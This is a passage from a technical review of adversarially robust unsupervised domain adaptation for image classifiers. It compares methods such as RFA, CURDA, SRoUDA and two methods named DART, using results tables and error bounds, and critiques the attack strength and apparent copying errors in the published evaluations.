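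The change from DANN to CDAN probably matters less by itself, since Lo and Patel found that ARTUDA had higher clean accuracy with CDAN than with DANN on VisDA. But ARTUDA can be very sensitive to the alignment method. On the PACS task from photographs to sketches, Wang and colleagues replaced DANN with MMD, which uses a kernel to compare the two feature distributions, and with CORAL, which compares how features vary together. Without a defence, clean accuracy was 74.0% with DANN, 68.7% with MMD and 68.2% with CORAL. With ARTUDA, it was 74.9%, 60.2% and 42.8%, and accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 69.2% with DANN to 31.6% with CORAL. An alignment method that works almost as well as DANN for ordinary adaptation can therefore work much worse when a consistency penalty depends on its predictions.

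## Robust teachers, pseudo-labels and alignment as substitutes for target labels

ARTUDA uses the model's current prediction on a clean photograph in place of the missing label. If robust training disturbs that prediction, it also changes the training target. Other methods for the same setting get their target from a network that is already robust, from labelled source images, or from pseudo-labels.

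### Copying features from robust networks

Domain adaptation usually starts from a network pretrained on ImageNet. Awais, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, began by replacing this network with one adversarially trained on ImageNet. With CDAN on VisDA, this raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 0% to 41.7% and lowered clean accuracy from 74.2% to 68.0%. In earlier work, robustness had persisted only when the pretrained features stayed fixed, whereas here adaptation retrained the whole network.

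Their method, RFA (robust feature adaptation), starts from a weakly robust student network and makes its features resemble those of more robust teachers. For a batch of b images, it computes the similarity between every pair of images from their features at one layer, and scales each row of the resulting table to length 1. If G is this table, the loss is

$$L_{\text{RFA}}=\sum_{\text{layers}}\frac{1}{b^2}\,\big\|G_{\text{teacher}}-G_{\text{student}}\big\|_F^2$$

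where the squared norm is the sum of the squared differences between entries. Suppose the teacher gives two photographs identical features, while the student gives them perpendicular ones. The teacher's table has 0.71 in every entry, the student's has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the loss is 0.29. RFA multiplies this loss by 1,000 and adds it to the source classification loss and the alignment loss. It needs no attack during adaptation.

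The loss compares similarities, so the student can arrange its features in a different order from the teacher's. On VisDA, matching the features directly with an L1 loss gave 54.5% clean accuracy and 18.9% accuracy under PGD, compared with 72.9% and 47.7% for RFA.

The main tests used MDD, which aligns the domains by comparing how much two classifiers disagree on each. The attack was 20-step PGD with a maximum perturbation of 3, presumably on the 0–255 scale.

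| Training | VisDA, clean | VisDA, PGD | Office-31, clean | Office-31, PGD | Office-Home, clean | Office-Home, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MDD | 72.2% | 4.0% | 88.3% | 1.7% | 67.9% | 5.8% |
| MDD from a robust network | 67.7% | 39.5% | 80.7% | 67.5% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
| RFA | 72.9% | 47.7% | 84.2% | 74.3% | 65.4% | 51.1% |

RFA did better than the robust starting network on both measures, but not with every alignment method. With DANN on VisDA, its accuracy under PGD was 34.1%, lower than the starting network's 38.2%.

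Robustness after RFA depends on the student's pretraining as well as on the teacher. In one comparison, a student with ordinary pretraining had 7.6% accuracy under PGD after RFA, while one with weakly robust pretraining had 40.6%. RFA also needs alignment. Without it, accuracy on VisDA was 44.7% on clean images and 11.1% under PGD.

The budget used to train the teachers determines whether the method is suited to improving robustness or clean accuracy. For robustness, Awais and colleagues used four teachers, trained with budgets of 3 and 5 in the Euclidean norm and 2 and 4 in the infinity norm, and picked one at random for each update. When they used teachers and students trained with very small budgets, clean accuracy with MDD rose from 72.2% to 79.4% on VisDA, from 88.3% to 90.2% on Office-31 and from 67.9% to 70.0% on Office-Home. The weakly robust starting network alone accounted for about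 half of the gain on VisDA.

RFA never uses the teacher's class predictions, so the teacher can't pass on a wrong label for a photograph. It can still represent a truck as similar to buses, and the student then learns that similarity. The robustness figures also need a stronger test because the paper's main tests don't include AutoAttack, though increasing PGD from 20 to 100 steps lowered accuracy only from 40.9% to 40.1% in one experiment.

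### Tying perturbed images to source classes

CURDA (class-consistent unsupervised robust domain adaptation) gives each target image a fixed reference among the labelled source images. Zhang, Chao and Yan introduced it in *Robustified Domain Adaptation* (2020) because they expected a direct consistency penalty to cause errors. Such a penalty pulls clean and perturbed features together, so perturbed features in the wrong class can pull the clean ones into it too.

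CURDA first trains a robust network on perturbed source images, with an extra loss that brings images of the same class together and separates the classes. It then freezes this network and uses its source features as anchors. For a source image and a target image whose features are a distance D apart, the loss is

$$\ell=\begin{cases}\tfrac12D^2 & \text{if their classes match}\\[2pt]\tfrac12\max(0,\,m-D)^2 & \text{if they differ}\end{cases}$$

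The method applies this loss to both the clean target image and its perturbed copy. On Office-31, where the margin m is 25, a pair 10 apart has a loss of 50 if it matches and 112.5 if it doesn't. A mismatched pair more than 25 apart adds nothing to the loss.

The target image's class is a pseudo-label, which comes from the robust source network early in training and from the adapted network once its predictions have settled. CURDA skips this loss for target images whose highest predicted class probability is below 0.85 on Office-31 or 0.90 on digits. It also applies the TRADES consistency penalty to all target images, so its experiments show the penalty's effect with and without anchors.

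The results below use ADDA, an alignment method similar to DANN but with a separate feature extractor for each domain. The attack was 40-step PGD with a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255.

| Training | Amazon → Webcam, clean | Amazon → Webcam, PGD | Webcam → Amazon, clean | Webcam → Amazon, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ADDA | 90.6% | 0.2% | 60.8% | 0.1% |
| Adversarial training on source | 89.4% | 18.8% | 57.8% | 7.2% |
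| The same, with the penalty on target | 46.5% | 37.7% | 31.6% | 20.7% |
| CURDA without the penalty | 86.9% | 85.4% | 59.5% | 53.6% |
| CURDA | 88.0% | 86.4% | 60.1% | 54.9% |

The consistency penalty roughly halved clean accuracy without anchors, but raised both clean and robust accuracy by about a point when anchors were used. Huang and colleagues found a similar drop in clean accuracy on this task when they retested ARTUDA with a budget more than three times as large, so the size of their budget may not have been the main cause.

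If a pseudo-label is wrong, CURDA pulls the clean and perturbed images towards the wrong anchors. The confidence threshold removes uncertain labels but not confident mistakes. Using the source network's labels throughout, instead of switching to the adapted network's, lowered accuracy under PGD from 86.4% to 74.4% on the Amazon-to-Webcam task.

CURDA's robustness on this task looks too high to accept without another test. PGD flipped only 1.6% of its predictions from right to wrong, whereas RobustBench's leading CIFAR-10 model loses 20 points of accuracy under AutoAttack at a similar budget. The datasets differ, but CURDA's published results use only PGD. The authors also selected the best model by its performance on the target training set, which presumably required that set's labels.

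### Updating the labelling model

Robust self-training, described earlier for images without a domain shift, trains a model on perturbed images with pseudo-labels from an ordinary classifier. SRoUDA (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2023) adapts this approach to a new domain. According to Wang and colleagues, it starts with a labelling model trained by ordinary domain adaptation, then alternates between adversarially training a second model on pseudo-labelled target images and improving the labelling model in a "meta-step".

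The meta-step comes from Meta Pseudo Labels, a 2021 method by Pham and colleagues, which works as follows:

1. The labelling model assigns pseudo-labels to a batch of unlabelled images.
2. The second model takes one gradient step on these labels.
3. The method measures the second model's loss on images with true labels. In domain adaptation, these are source images.
4. It works out how the pseudo-labels affected that loss, and changes the labelling model to make helpful labels more likely and harmful ones less likely.

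To a first approximation, a pseudo-label helps if its gradient points in the same direction as the gradient from the true labels. Suppose the labelling model labels a photographed truck as a bus. If training on that label makes the second model worse at recognising synthetic trucks, the meta-step makes the labelling model less likely to predict "bus" for that photograph. If the mistake does no harm on synthetic images, the meta-step provides no signal to correct it.

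Wang and colleagues' tests suggest that this feedback can also make the labels worse. When adapting from sketches to art paintings on PACS, SRoUDA had a clean accuracy of 24.5%, compared with 62.4% for adversarial training with fixed pseudo-labels. They removed SRoUDA's own image augmentation so that every method used the same kind, and the original version might do better.

### A bound on target error under attack

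DART (2024) also trains on perturbed target images with pseudo-labels, but Wang and colleagues derive its loss from a bound on robust target error. For two classes, with high probability,

$$L_{\text{adv}}(h;T)\ \le\ L(h;S)+\max_{\tilde T}\big[d(S,\tilde T)+2\gamma(S,\tilde T)\big]+\text{sampling gap}$$

L(h; S) is classifier h's ordinary error on the source sample, and L_adv(h; T) is its error on the target under attack. T̃ is any copy of the target sample in which an attacker has perturbed each image within the budget without changing its true label. The divergence d ranges from 0 to 2 and measures how well the available classifiers can distinguish the domains. The joint error γ is the lowest combined error that one classifier can achieve on S and T̃. For classifiers of limited complexity, the sampling gap shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of images.

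The idea of the proof is short:

1. An attacker who perturbs every target image replaces the target domain with a perturbed one. Robust error on the original is the highest ordinary error on any of these perturbed domains.
2. Ben-David and colleagues' bound applies to each perturbed domain, so the error there is at most the source error plus ½d + γ.
3. The source error doesn't depend on the target perturbation, so only d and γ need a worst case. The proof finds the worst case of each separately, and combining them doubles both terms.
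4. Replacing the full distributions with samples adds the sampling gap.

Suppose the source error is 5% and, for the worst perturbed target, d is 0.2 and γ is 10%. The bound is then 5% + 20% + 20% = 45%, plus the gap. The guarantee is loose even for favourable values, and computing γ requires target labels.

To obtain a training loss, Wang and colleagues replace γ with something they can estimate. The best joint classifier has no higher error than h itself, so γ is at most L(h; S) + L(h; T̃). Substituting this gives

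$$L_{\text{adv}}(h;T)\ \le\ 3L(h;S)+\max_{\tilde T}\big[d(S,\tilde T)+2L(h;\tilde T)\big]+\text{sampling gap}$$

They then replace the divergence with an alignment loss Ω, such as DANN's, the true target labels with pseudo-labels ŷ, and the fixed factors with adjustable weights:

$$\min_h\ L(h;S)+\max_{\tilde T}\big[\lambda_1\,\Omega(S,\tilde T)+\lambda_2\,L(h;\tilde T,\hat y)\big]$$

The second inequality motivates the loss but guarantees little, because its right-hand side includes twice the robust error on the target sample, which is almost the quantity it is meant to bound. The inequality no longer applies once pseudo-labels replace true labels.

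### What DART changes in training

DART's attack uses PGD to find a perturbation that raises two losses together, making the model's prediction differ from the pseudo-label and the target image easier to distinguish from source images. ARTUDA's attack uses only the change in prediction. DART aligns source images only with perturbed target images, whereas ARTUDA also aligns them with clean ones. The source images can be clean or perturbed.

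The pseudo-labels initially come from an ordinary DANN model. At regular intervals, DART measures the current model's clean accuracy on labelled target validation images. If this model is more accurate than the labelling model, DART replaces the labelling model with a copy of it and relabels the target images.

All the methods in the comparison used the validation labels to choose their settings, but DART also used them during training. The validation set for VisDA's synthetic-to-photograph task has about 5,500 labelled photographs. Wang and colleagues say that a label-free criterion could replace these labels, but they don't measure how much that would reduce accuracy.

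An ablation on three tasks separates the parts. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training | SVHN → MNIST | Synthetic digits → MNIST-M | Photo → Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DART without alignment | 95.0% / 90.8% | 67.2% / 44.8% | 79.1% / 76.1% |
| DART without the pseudo-label loss | 84.8% / 81.2% | 65.7% / 53.3% | 72.3% / 60.6% |
| DART with fixed pseudo-labels | 87.3% / 85.1% | 65.6% / 55.5% | 79.3% / 75.4% |
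| DART with the current model's labels | 96.9% / 95.9% | 70.6% / 63.4% | 75.5% / 67.9% |
| TRADES with DART's updated labels | 97.1% / 96.6% | 68.5% / 63.1% | 78.5% / 76.1% |
| DART | 98.7% / 98.2% | 75.2% / 66.5% | 82.5% / 79.5% |

Constantly updating the labels helped on both digit tasks but hurt on sketches, where fixed labels were 7.5 points better under AutoAttack. DART's validation check removes the need to choose between updated and fixed labels. On SVHN to MNIST, TRADES with the same labels was only 1.6 points less robust than DART, so most of the benefit came from the updated labels. On the other two tasks, the gap was 3.4 points.

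### Results under AutoAttack

The full comparison includes the ARTUDA results from the previous section and uses the same 46 source-target pairs and budget of 2/255. Each cell again gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over three repetitions.

| Training | Digits, 20 pairs | Office-Home, 12 pairs | PACS, 12 pairs | VisDA, 2 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DANN | 69.9% / 53.4% | 57.4% / 0.4% | 81.1% / 3.6% | 73.0% / 0.0% |
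| TRADES on source images | 71.1% / 62.0% | 48.4% / 30.1% | 66.1% / 45.9% | 36.5% / 28.9% |
| Adversarial training, fixed pseudo-labels | 73.8% / 68.6% | 52.7% / 39.8% | 82.0% / 69.6% | 77.7% / 69.6% |
| TRADES, fixed pseudo-labels | 73.9% / 69.4% | 53.0% / 40.6% | 82.7% / 71.1% | 76.6% / 69.1% |
| ARTUDA | 74.3% / 70.3% | 54.6% / 37.1% | 74.6% / 58.1% | 58.9% / 46.2% |
| SRoUDA | 73.7% / 68.8% | 51.3% / 38.7% | 76.1% / 64.0% | 64.7% / 51.2% |
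| DART, clean source | 78.3% / 74.4% | 56.4% / 39.6% | 85.5% / 72.6% | 78.4% / 71.3% |
| DART, perturbed source | 77.8% / 73.9% | 55.6% / 41.6% | 84.4% / 72.2% | 77.6% / 70.6% |

Wang and colleagues report an average relative gain in robust accuracy of more than 5.5% across the 20 digit pairs. This matches the PGD results, where DART had 74.5% and ARTUDA 70.6%, a difference of 3.9 percentage points. Under AutoAttack, the difference was 4.1 points.

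DART's lead over earlier robust adaptation methods was much larger on VisDA, but the simple pseudo-label baselines came close to DART. The better baseline was 1.0 point behind the best DART version in the table on Office-Home, 1.5 points on PACS and 1.7 on VisDA. In adaptation from synthetic images to photographs, adversarial training with fixed pseudo-labels had 69.6% clean accuracy and 57.5% under AutoAttack, while DART with clean source images had 69.5% and 57.5%. DART's whole advantage over the baselines on VisDA came from adaptation in the opposite direction, from photographs to synthetic images.

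Both DART and fixed pseudo-labels gave higher clean accuracy than ordinary DANN on every benchmark except Office-Home. One possible explanation, from Wei and colleagues' theory, is that a stable classifier trained on mostly correct pseudo-labels can correct some of the wrong ones. But the comparison did not include a model trained on the same pseudo-labels without perturbations, so part of the gain might come from further training on target images.

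The gain in clean accuracy didn't always hold at larger perturbation budgets. In adaptation from photographs to art paintings, ordinary DANN had 89.1% clean accuracy, while DART with clean source images had 85.2% at a budget of 2/255 and 52.8% at 8/255. DART's accuracy under PGD at 8/255 was 28.1%.

### Why imperfect pseudo-labels can work

If a share q of the pseudo-labels is wrong and an attacker can make the model contradict the pseudo-label on a share e of the images, robust accuracy on the whole set is at least 1 − q − e. This is because all the other images have correct pseudo-labels that the attacker cannot make the model contradict. With q at 33% and e at 10%, robust accuracy is at least 57%. A consistency penalty gives no such lower bound, because the model's current predictions can all become wrong together.

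The VisDA results fit this explanation. In this transfer from synthetic images to photographs, all of Wang and colleagues' methods started from a DANN model with about 67% clean accuracy. ARTUDA lowered clean accuracy to 45.2%, while training with DANN's fixed labels raised it to 69.6%. ARTUDA also did badly on the three PACS pairs with sketches as the source, averaging 45.5% clean accuracy, compared with 70.5% for ordinary DANN and 79.4% for DART.

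As the previous section noted, Lo and Patel's pseudo-label training failed on the same VisDA task, and label errors alone don't explain why. Wang and colleagues started from the trained DANN model, froze batch normalisation and tuned the settings with target labels. Any of these choices could have prevented the same failure, but neither group tested them separately.

Pseudo-labels fail when most of them are wrong. In Wang and colleagues' tests, ordinary DANN adapted from MNIST to SVHN classified only 21.8% of images correctly. DART with clean source images reached 22.5% clean accuracy and 19.0% under AutoAttack. Its validation check can't produce a better labelling model, only reject a worse one.

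*Towards Trustworthy Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2024) continues this line of work with MIRoUDA, which combines self-training, two models and a loss based on mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Huang and colleagues compare MIRoUDA with DART (2025), an unrelated method described in the next section.

### Adapting without source images

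Sometimes a user has a trained source model but not the images it was trained on. *A Comprehensive Survey on Source-free Domain Adaptation* (2023) describes self-training as the most popular approach in this setting, usually with pseudo-labels, entropy minimisation or contrastive learning, which pulls the representations of related images together and pushes others apart. These methods are designed to improve clean accuracy, but pseudo-labels can also support adversarial training, because attacking a pseudo-labelled image requires no source images.

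Wang and colleagues' fixed pseudo-label baselines partly test this idea. DANN first labels the photographs, and adversarial training then uses only those. From synthetic images to photographs, this matched DART under AutoAttack, even though DART also trained on the source images. But averaged over both VisDA directions, the target-only model classified only 37.7% of clean source images correctly, compared with 80.9% for DART trained with clean source images.

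The baseline isn't fully source-free, because DANN needs source and target images together to produce the first labels. A model trained only on synthetic images would label the photographs much less accurately. In Awais and colleagues' tests on VisDA, such a model had 43.1% clean accuracy, compared with 71.3% for DANN. With labels that poor, the calculation above can guarantee no more than 43.1% robust accuracy, even if no attack can make the new model contradict those labels. A source-free method would therefore probably need to improve its pseudo-labels before training against attacks.

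## DART (2025): a frozen clean model as the reference

DART (Disentangled Adversarial Robustness Training) freezes an ordinary adapted model and trains a second network to copy that model's class probabilities and internal features. Wang and colleagues' fixed pseudo-label baselines take only one class name for each target image from such a model. Huang and colleagues published DART online in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* in December 2025.

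### The entanglement claim

In ARTUDA and similar methods, one network makes both the clean and the perturbed prediction, and the consistency penalty pushes the two to agree. Huang and colleagues argue that errors on perturbed images can then spread to clean ones, because target images have no labels to keep the clean predictions correct. They call this entanglement. Zhang and colleagues gave much the same reason in 2020 for CURDA's fixed anchors.

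Suppose a network that classifies photographs as "truck" or "bus" gives "truck" a probability of 0.6 on a clean photograph of a truck and 0.2 on the perturbed copy. The KL penalty pushes the perturbed logit up with a gradient of 0.40, but it also pushes the clean logit down with a gradient of 0.43. If both logits could move freely, they would meet at a probability of about 0.37, and the network would classify the clean photograph as a bus. With a true label, the classification loss would push the clean logit up with a gradient of 0.40 and almost cancel this downward push.

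TRADES has this direct pull, but VAT, UAT and ARTUDA do not, because they hold the clean prediction constant. Even in those three methods, training on the perturbed copy changes parameters that the clean prediction also depends on.

DART (2025) does not remove this second effect, because its student uses the same parameters for clean and perturbed images. Huang and colleagues overstate the separation when they describe clean images as entirely independent of perturbed ones.

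### Two bounds from one inequality

Huang and colleagues support their argument with two bounds on the sum of clean error and error under attack. Let e(h) be the clean error of a classifier h, ẽ(h) its error on perturbed images x̃, and Δ the share of images on which two predictions differ. The first bound is

$$e(h)+\tilde e(h)\ \le\ \Delta\big(h(\tilde x),h(x)\big)+2\,e(h)$$

If the prediction on a perturbed image is wrong, either it differs from the clean prediction or the clean prediction is also wrong. Error under attack is therefore at most the disagreement plus the clean error, and adding the clean error to both sides gives the bound. For example, if the clean error is 30% and an attack changes 20% of predictions, the error under attack is at most 50%, and the two errors add up to at most 80%.

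The second bound compares both of h's predictions with those of a frozen teacher t on the clean image:

$$e(h)+\tilde e(h)\ \le\ \Delta\big(h(\tilde x),t(x)\big)+\Delta\big(h(x),t(x)\big)+2\,e(t)$$

Both terms of the first bound are zero for a classifier that is always right and never changes its prediction under perturbation, so the inequality allows training to reduce them together. Huang and colleagues say the terms conflict because the attacker tries to move the perturbed prediction away from the true label, but the evidence for this has to come from experiments.

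The second bound is not generally tighter either. By the triangle inequality, its two disagreement terms add up to at least the disagreement in the first bound, so it can be lower only if the teacher has a lower clean error than the student. It also counts every teacher mistake that the student corrects as a disagreement. Suppose the teacher has 30% clean error, and the student corrects a sixth of these mistakes without making new ones, which gives it 25% clean error. If an attack changes 20% of the student's predictions, the first bound is 20% + 2 × 25% = 70%, while the second is at least 20% + 2 × 30% = 80%.

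It is useful in practice because training can measure both disagreements without labels, while the teacher's error stays fixed. If the student collapsed into predicting one class, it would disagree with the teacher on most images and the loss would rise. Fixed pseudo-labels guard against collapse in the same way.

The teacher's errors still limit the guarantee. CDAN, one of the teachers, has 11.8% clean error on Office-31, so the bound cannot fall below 23.6%. A student that copied the teacher perfectly on every clean and perturbed image would have 11.8% error on both. In the theorem, t is the most accurate classifier available for the target, but the experiments use an ordinary adapted model. The inequality holds for any teacher, but the guarantee is useless if the teacher is poor.

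### The two-step algorithm

The first step produces the teacher, and the second trains the student on target images alone:

1. Train an ordinary adaptation model on labelled source images and unlabelled target images, then freeze it as the teacher.
2. Start the student from the teacher's parameters. For each batch of target images, take the teacher's predicted classes as pseudo-labels.
3. Perturb each image with I-FGSM, a series of small FGSM steps, to raise the classification loss on its pseudo-label.
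4. Update the student so that its predictions on the clean and perturbed images match the teacher's clean prediction, and its clean features match the teacher's.

For each image, the student's loss is

$$w(x)\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(t(x)\,\|\,h(\tilde x)\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(t(x)\,\|\,h(x)\big)\Big]+\mathrm{MSE}\big(F_t(x),F_h(x)\big),\qquad w(x)=1+\frac{1}{\log c}\sum_k t_k(x)\log t_k(x)$$

F_t and F_h are the teacher's and student's features, MSE is their mean squared difference, and c is the number of classes. The weight w is 1 when the teacher assigns all probability to one class and 0 when it assigns every class the same probability.

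This weight does little to filter out doubtful labels when there are many classes. If the teacher is split evenly between two of Office-31's 31 classes, the image still has a weight of 0.80. The weight would be 0.72 on VisDA, which has 12 classes, and zero only in a two-class problem. A confident but wrong label gets almost full weight regardless of the number of classes.

### The reported results

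The base method is CDAN for the image benchmarks below and PL-Mix, which uses pseudo-labels, for Amazon Reviews. Amazon Reviews is a text dataset in which the model classifies reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods as positive or negative. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under 40 steps of I-FGSM.

| Training | Office-31, 6 pairs | Office-Home, 12 pairs | VisDA, synthetic to real | Amazon Reviews, 12 pairs |
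|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 88.2% / 34.7% | 68.9% / 34.5% | 79.0% / 48.6% | 93.7% / 33.2% |
| Adversarial training | 69.9% / 59.1% | 57.3% / 50.1% | 62.5% / 50.9% | 86.9% / 48.3% |
| TRADES | 78.8% / 63.9% | 62.9% / 57.7% | 66.7% / 59.8% | not reported |
| DART (2025) | 88.0% / 87.4% | 66.6% / 66.6% | 77.0% / 76.9% | 90.7% / 58.9% |

Taken at face value, the results in DART (2025) show that the method makes an image classifier almost immune to the attack and lowers its clean accuracy by at most 2.3 points. The result on reviews is much weaker. Accuracy under attack is 58.9%, only a little better than the 50% or so expected from guessing.

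The student inherits the teacher's weaknesses. With MDD as the base method on VisDA, the teacher classified 43.6% of trucks correctly and the student 37.8%. The CDAN student's reported accuracy on trucks is 97.9%, compared with 36.4% for its teacher, but this looks like a copying error. The CDAN student's clean and attacked accuracies for trains and trucks are identical to the MDD student's for horses and knives, and its class accuracies average 80.0%, not the 77.0% reported.

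DART (2025) was not clearly better than every earlier method, even in these tables. RAT, a 2023 method for adaptation without source images, has 87.7% clean and 87.7% attacked accuracy on Office-31, and 69.7% and 69.3% on Office-Home. These figures come from the RAT paper, which may have used a different attack from DART's. The comparison with RFA has the same problem, because RFA's figures in the main tables match those that Awais and colleagues measured with their own attack.

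### How strong was the attack?

The attack could change each input value by up to 0.1, in steps of 0.05. Huang and colleagues describe it as more powerful than usual, but it had surprisingly little effect on undefended models. MDD on Office-31 still had 36.0% accuracy in their test, compared with 1.7% in Awais and colleagues' test, which used 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 3, presumably on the 0–255 scale.

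The limit of 0.1 is about 25/255 if pixel values range from 0 to 1. It might instead apply to normalised inputs, which for ImageNet networks usually means pixel values divided by about 0.225. The limit would then be about 6/255, still twice the budget of the attack that reduced accuracy to almost zero.

Undefended models are normally this fragile even at smaller budgets. *A Step Towards Robust Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (Desale, Mishra and Sinha, 2026) reports that 20-step PGD at 2/255 cut DANN's accuracy from 92.3% to 1.0% in adaptation from cartoons to photographs. Accuracy under the same attack was 25.8% in adaptation from cartoons to sketches. In the VisDA tests of DART (2025), however, undefended CDAN still classified 92.1% of knives correctly under attack.

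The step size may be part of the problem. I-FGSM starts at the clean image and each step is half the limit, so the attack can change each value only by −0.1, −0.05, 0, 0.05 or 0.1 and cannot make finer adjustments. But the step size can't explain everything, because a single FGSM step with a budget of 3/255 reduced the accuracy of Lo and Patel's undefended DANN to 21.2% on VisDA.

Some of the student's results also show directly that the attack missed the worst case. True robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, yet on the transfer from Amazon to Webcam, DART (2025) had 94.1% clean accuracy and 94.7% accuracy under attack.

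Huang and colleagues also ran PGD and AutoAttack. The averages for Office-31, with CDAN as the base, were:

| Training | Clean | I-FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 88.2% | 34.7% | 35.7% | 12.5% |
| Adversarial training | 69.9% | 59.1% | 66.3% | 25.8% |
| TRADES | 78.8% | 63.9% | 64.7% | 32.8% |
| DART (2025) | 88.0% | 87.4% | 86.7% | 84.9% |

The two baselines' robust accuracy was more than 30 points lower under AutoAttack than under I-FGSM, so the main results had greatly overstated their robustness. DART (2025) lost 2.5 points. On Office-Home, its robust accuracy fell from 66.6% under I-FGSM to 63.4% under AutoAttack, while that of TRADES fell from 57.7% to 31.4%.

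AutoAttack did not work as intended in this evaluation, which weakens this evidence for DART (2025). On two Office-Home pairs, accuracy is higher under AutoAttack than on clean images (67.2% versus 66.2% from art to product images, and 72.1% versus 71.8% from art to photographs). AutoAttack's standard code perturbs only images that the model already classifies correctly, so accuracy under attack can't exceed clean accuracy when both are measured on the same model and images. The evaluation must have differed from the standard procedure in some way.

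The perturbations may have come from the wrong network. Huang and colleagues define a perturbed image as one that raises the loss of "the UDA classifier", a name they also use for part of the ordinary adapted model. They don't say which network's gradients the tests used. If the tests used the teacher's, the student faced a black-box attack designed against another network. This would explain how attacked accuracy could exceed clean accuracy, and why a student trained on the teacher's perturbations withstood them so well. It would not explain the undefended models' high scores, because those models would have been attacked using their own gradients.

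The results on DomainNet, which has about 600,000 images in 345 classes, look very different. Huang and colleagues tested AutoAttack on 20 pairs of its domains. Averaging their figures for each method gives:

| Method | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| RFA | 22.7% | 9.8% |
| ARTUDA | 33.6% | 12.0% |
| SRoUDA | 29.7% | 18.8% |
| DART (2025) | 38.1% | 18.0% |

DART (2025) had the highest clean accuracy, but AutoAttack changed more than half of its correct predictions to wrong ones, and SRoUDA was slightly more robust. This weakness had not shown up under I-FGSM. When adapting from sketches to photographs, the DART (2025) student with MCC, another base adaptation method, had 52.0% clean accuracy, 48.7% under I-FGSM and 14.6% under AutoAttack. Having more classes gives an attacker more wrong answers to target, which may partly explain why AutoAttack did so much more damage on DomainNet than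 on Office-31. But the DomainNet figures also look more like the results of a working attack on a real defence than the Office-31 figures do.

Wang and colleagues' tests of fixed pseudo-labels suggest what to expect from a frozen, ordinarily trained reference model. On Office-Home, AutoAttack at 2/255 lowered their adversarially trained model's accuracy by 12.9 points. AutoAttack lowered DART (2025)'s accuracy by only 3.2 points, with a perturbation limit that could be nearly 13 times as large. Soft labels and a feature loss seem unlikely to explain this difference.

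The AutoAttack comparison on Office-Home contains another apparent copying error, which overstates DART (2025)'s advantage over SRoUDA. The table lists SRoUDA's averages as 60.1% clean and 54.7% under AutoAttack, but these are its results for one pair, clip art to art. Its 12 results average 66.8% and 61.3%. DART (2025) therefore leads by 2.1 points under AutoAttack, not 8.7, and its clean accuracy is 0.2 points lower.

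### Testing on the training images

Huang and colleagues used all the target images for both training and testing. Many adaptation papers do this, but it is especially misleading for robustness, which often carries over poorly to new images. The student in DART (2025) is given no true labels for these images, but it is trained to give the same answer for perturbed copies of the exact images it is tested on.

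If the perturbations come from the frozen teacher, the task may be even easier. The teacher never changes, so the same image gets nearly the same perturbation each time, apart from any random cropping or flipping. The student could learn to recognise these particular perturbed images without becoming robust to others.

In one experiment, Huang and colleagues trained the teacher with the true labels of the Office-31 target images, and the student reached 100% clean accuracy. They reasonably present this as evidence that a better teacher gives a better student. But the target images were also the test images, so the result doesn't measure accuracy on new images.

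DART also compares perturbations generated with pseudo-labels to those generated with true labels. On Office-Home, clean and attacked accuracy were both 66.6% with pseudo-labels. With true labels, clean accuracy was 66.9% and attacked accuracy was 66.8%. This fits the first section's point that true labels give an attacker little advantage, but it can't show that either version of the attack was strong.

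### Was the direct link to blame?

The clean accuracies are better evidence about entanglement because they don't depend on the attack used in testing, but they don't fit the claim well. The adversarial training baseline trains on labelled, perturbed source images. It also aligns clean target images with clean source images, and perturbed target images with perturbed source images. Huang and colleagues list no penalty for differences between its predictions on clean and perturbed target images. The TRADES baseline has this penalty, yet it lost 9.4 points of clean accuracy on Office-31, compared with 18.3 for adversarial training.

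Both baselines train on perturbed source images, whereas the second step of DART (2025) uses no source images. Lo and Patel found that adding perturbed source images to ARTUDA lowered clean accuracy on VisDA by about 10 points. Training on these images may account for much of what Huang and colleagues attribute to entanglement.

The loss of clean accuracy also depends on the base method. With UPA, which adapts a model without source images, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on Office-31 only from 88.4% to 86.6%. DART (2025) kept it at 88.4% and reached 78.0% accuracy under I-FGSM, compared with 74.9% for adversarial training. This advantage is smaller than the one over CDAN's baselines.

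One of those baselines may also have had an unrelated fault. When transferring from DSLR to Amazon, CDAN with adversarial training correctly classified 35.8% of clean images but 47.9% of images perturbed by PGD. A possible explanation is that its batch normalisation statistics fit perturbed images better than clean ones.

The ablation on two Office-31 pairs, Webcam to Amazon and Amazon to Webcam, comes closer to isolating the effect of the frozen teacher. The last three rows are averages of the main results for the same pairs.

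| Training | Clean | I-FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| DART (2025), full loss | 82.7% | 82.0% |
| Without the feature loss | 76.6% | 65.5% |
| Without the KL loss on clean images | 76.5% | 62.5% |
| Only the KL loss on perturbed images | 66.4% | 54.3% |
| Only the losses on clean images | 78.9% | 34.7% |
| Undefended CDAN | 82.8% | 33.5% |
| CDAN with adversarial training | 54.0% | 47.3% |
| CDAN with TRADES | 69.0% | 50.3% |

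When the student trained only on perturbed images, its target was still the frozen teacher's clean prediction, and nothing directly linked its own clean and perturbed predictions. Its clean accuracy still fell to 66.4%, slightly below that of TRADES. Freezing the reference was therefore not enough to protect it. Adding the losses on clean images raised clean accuracy by 16.3 points, so DART (2025) seems to preserve it mainly by continuing to train on clean images.

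This agrees with the second bound, which includes the student's disagreement with the teacher on clean images. It doesn't support the idea that the direct link caused the damage. Shared parameters are a simpler explanation, because learning to classify perturbed images can change the clean predictions whether or not the reference is frozen.

In the ablation, training the student with only the clean losses lowered its clean accuracy from the teacher's 82.8% to 78.9%. This drop is hard to explain because the student starts as a copy of the teacher and already matches it perfectly on clean images, so the training should change almost nothing. Differences of a few points between the other rows may have the same unknown cause.

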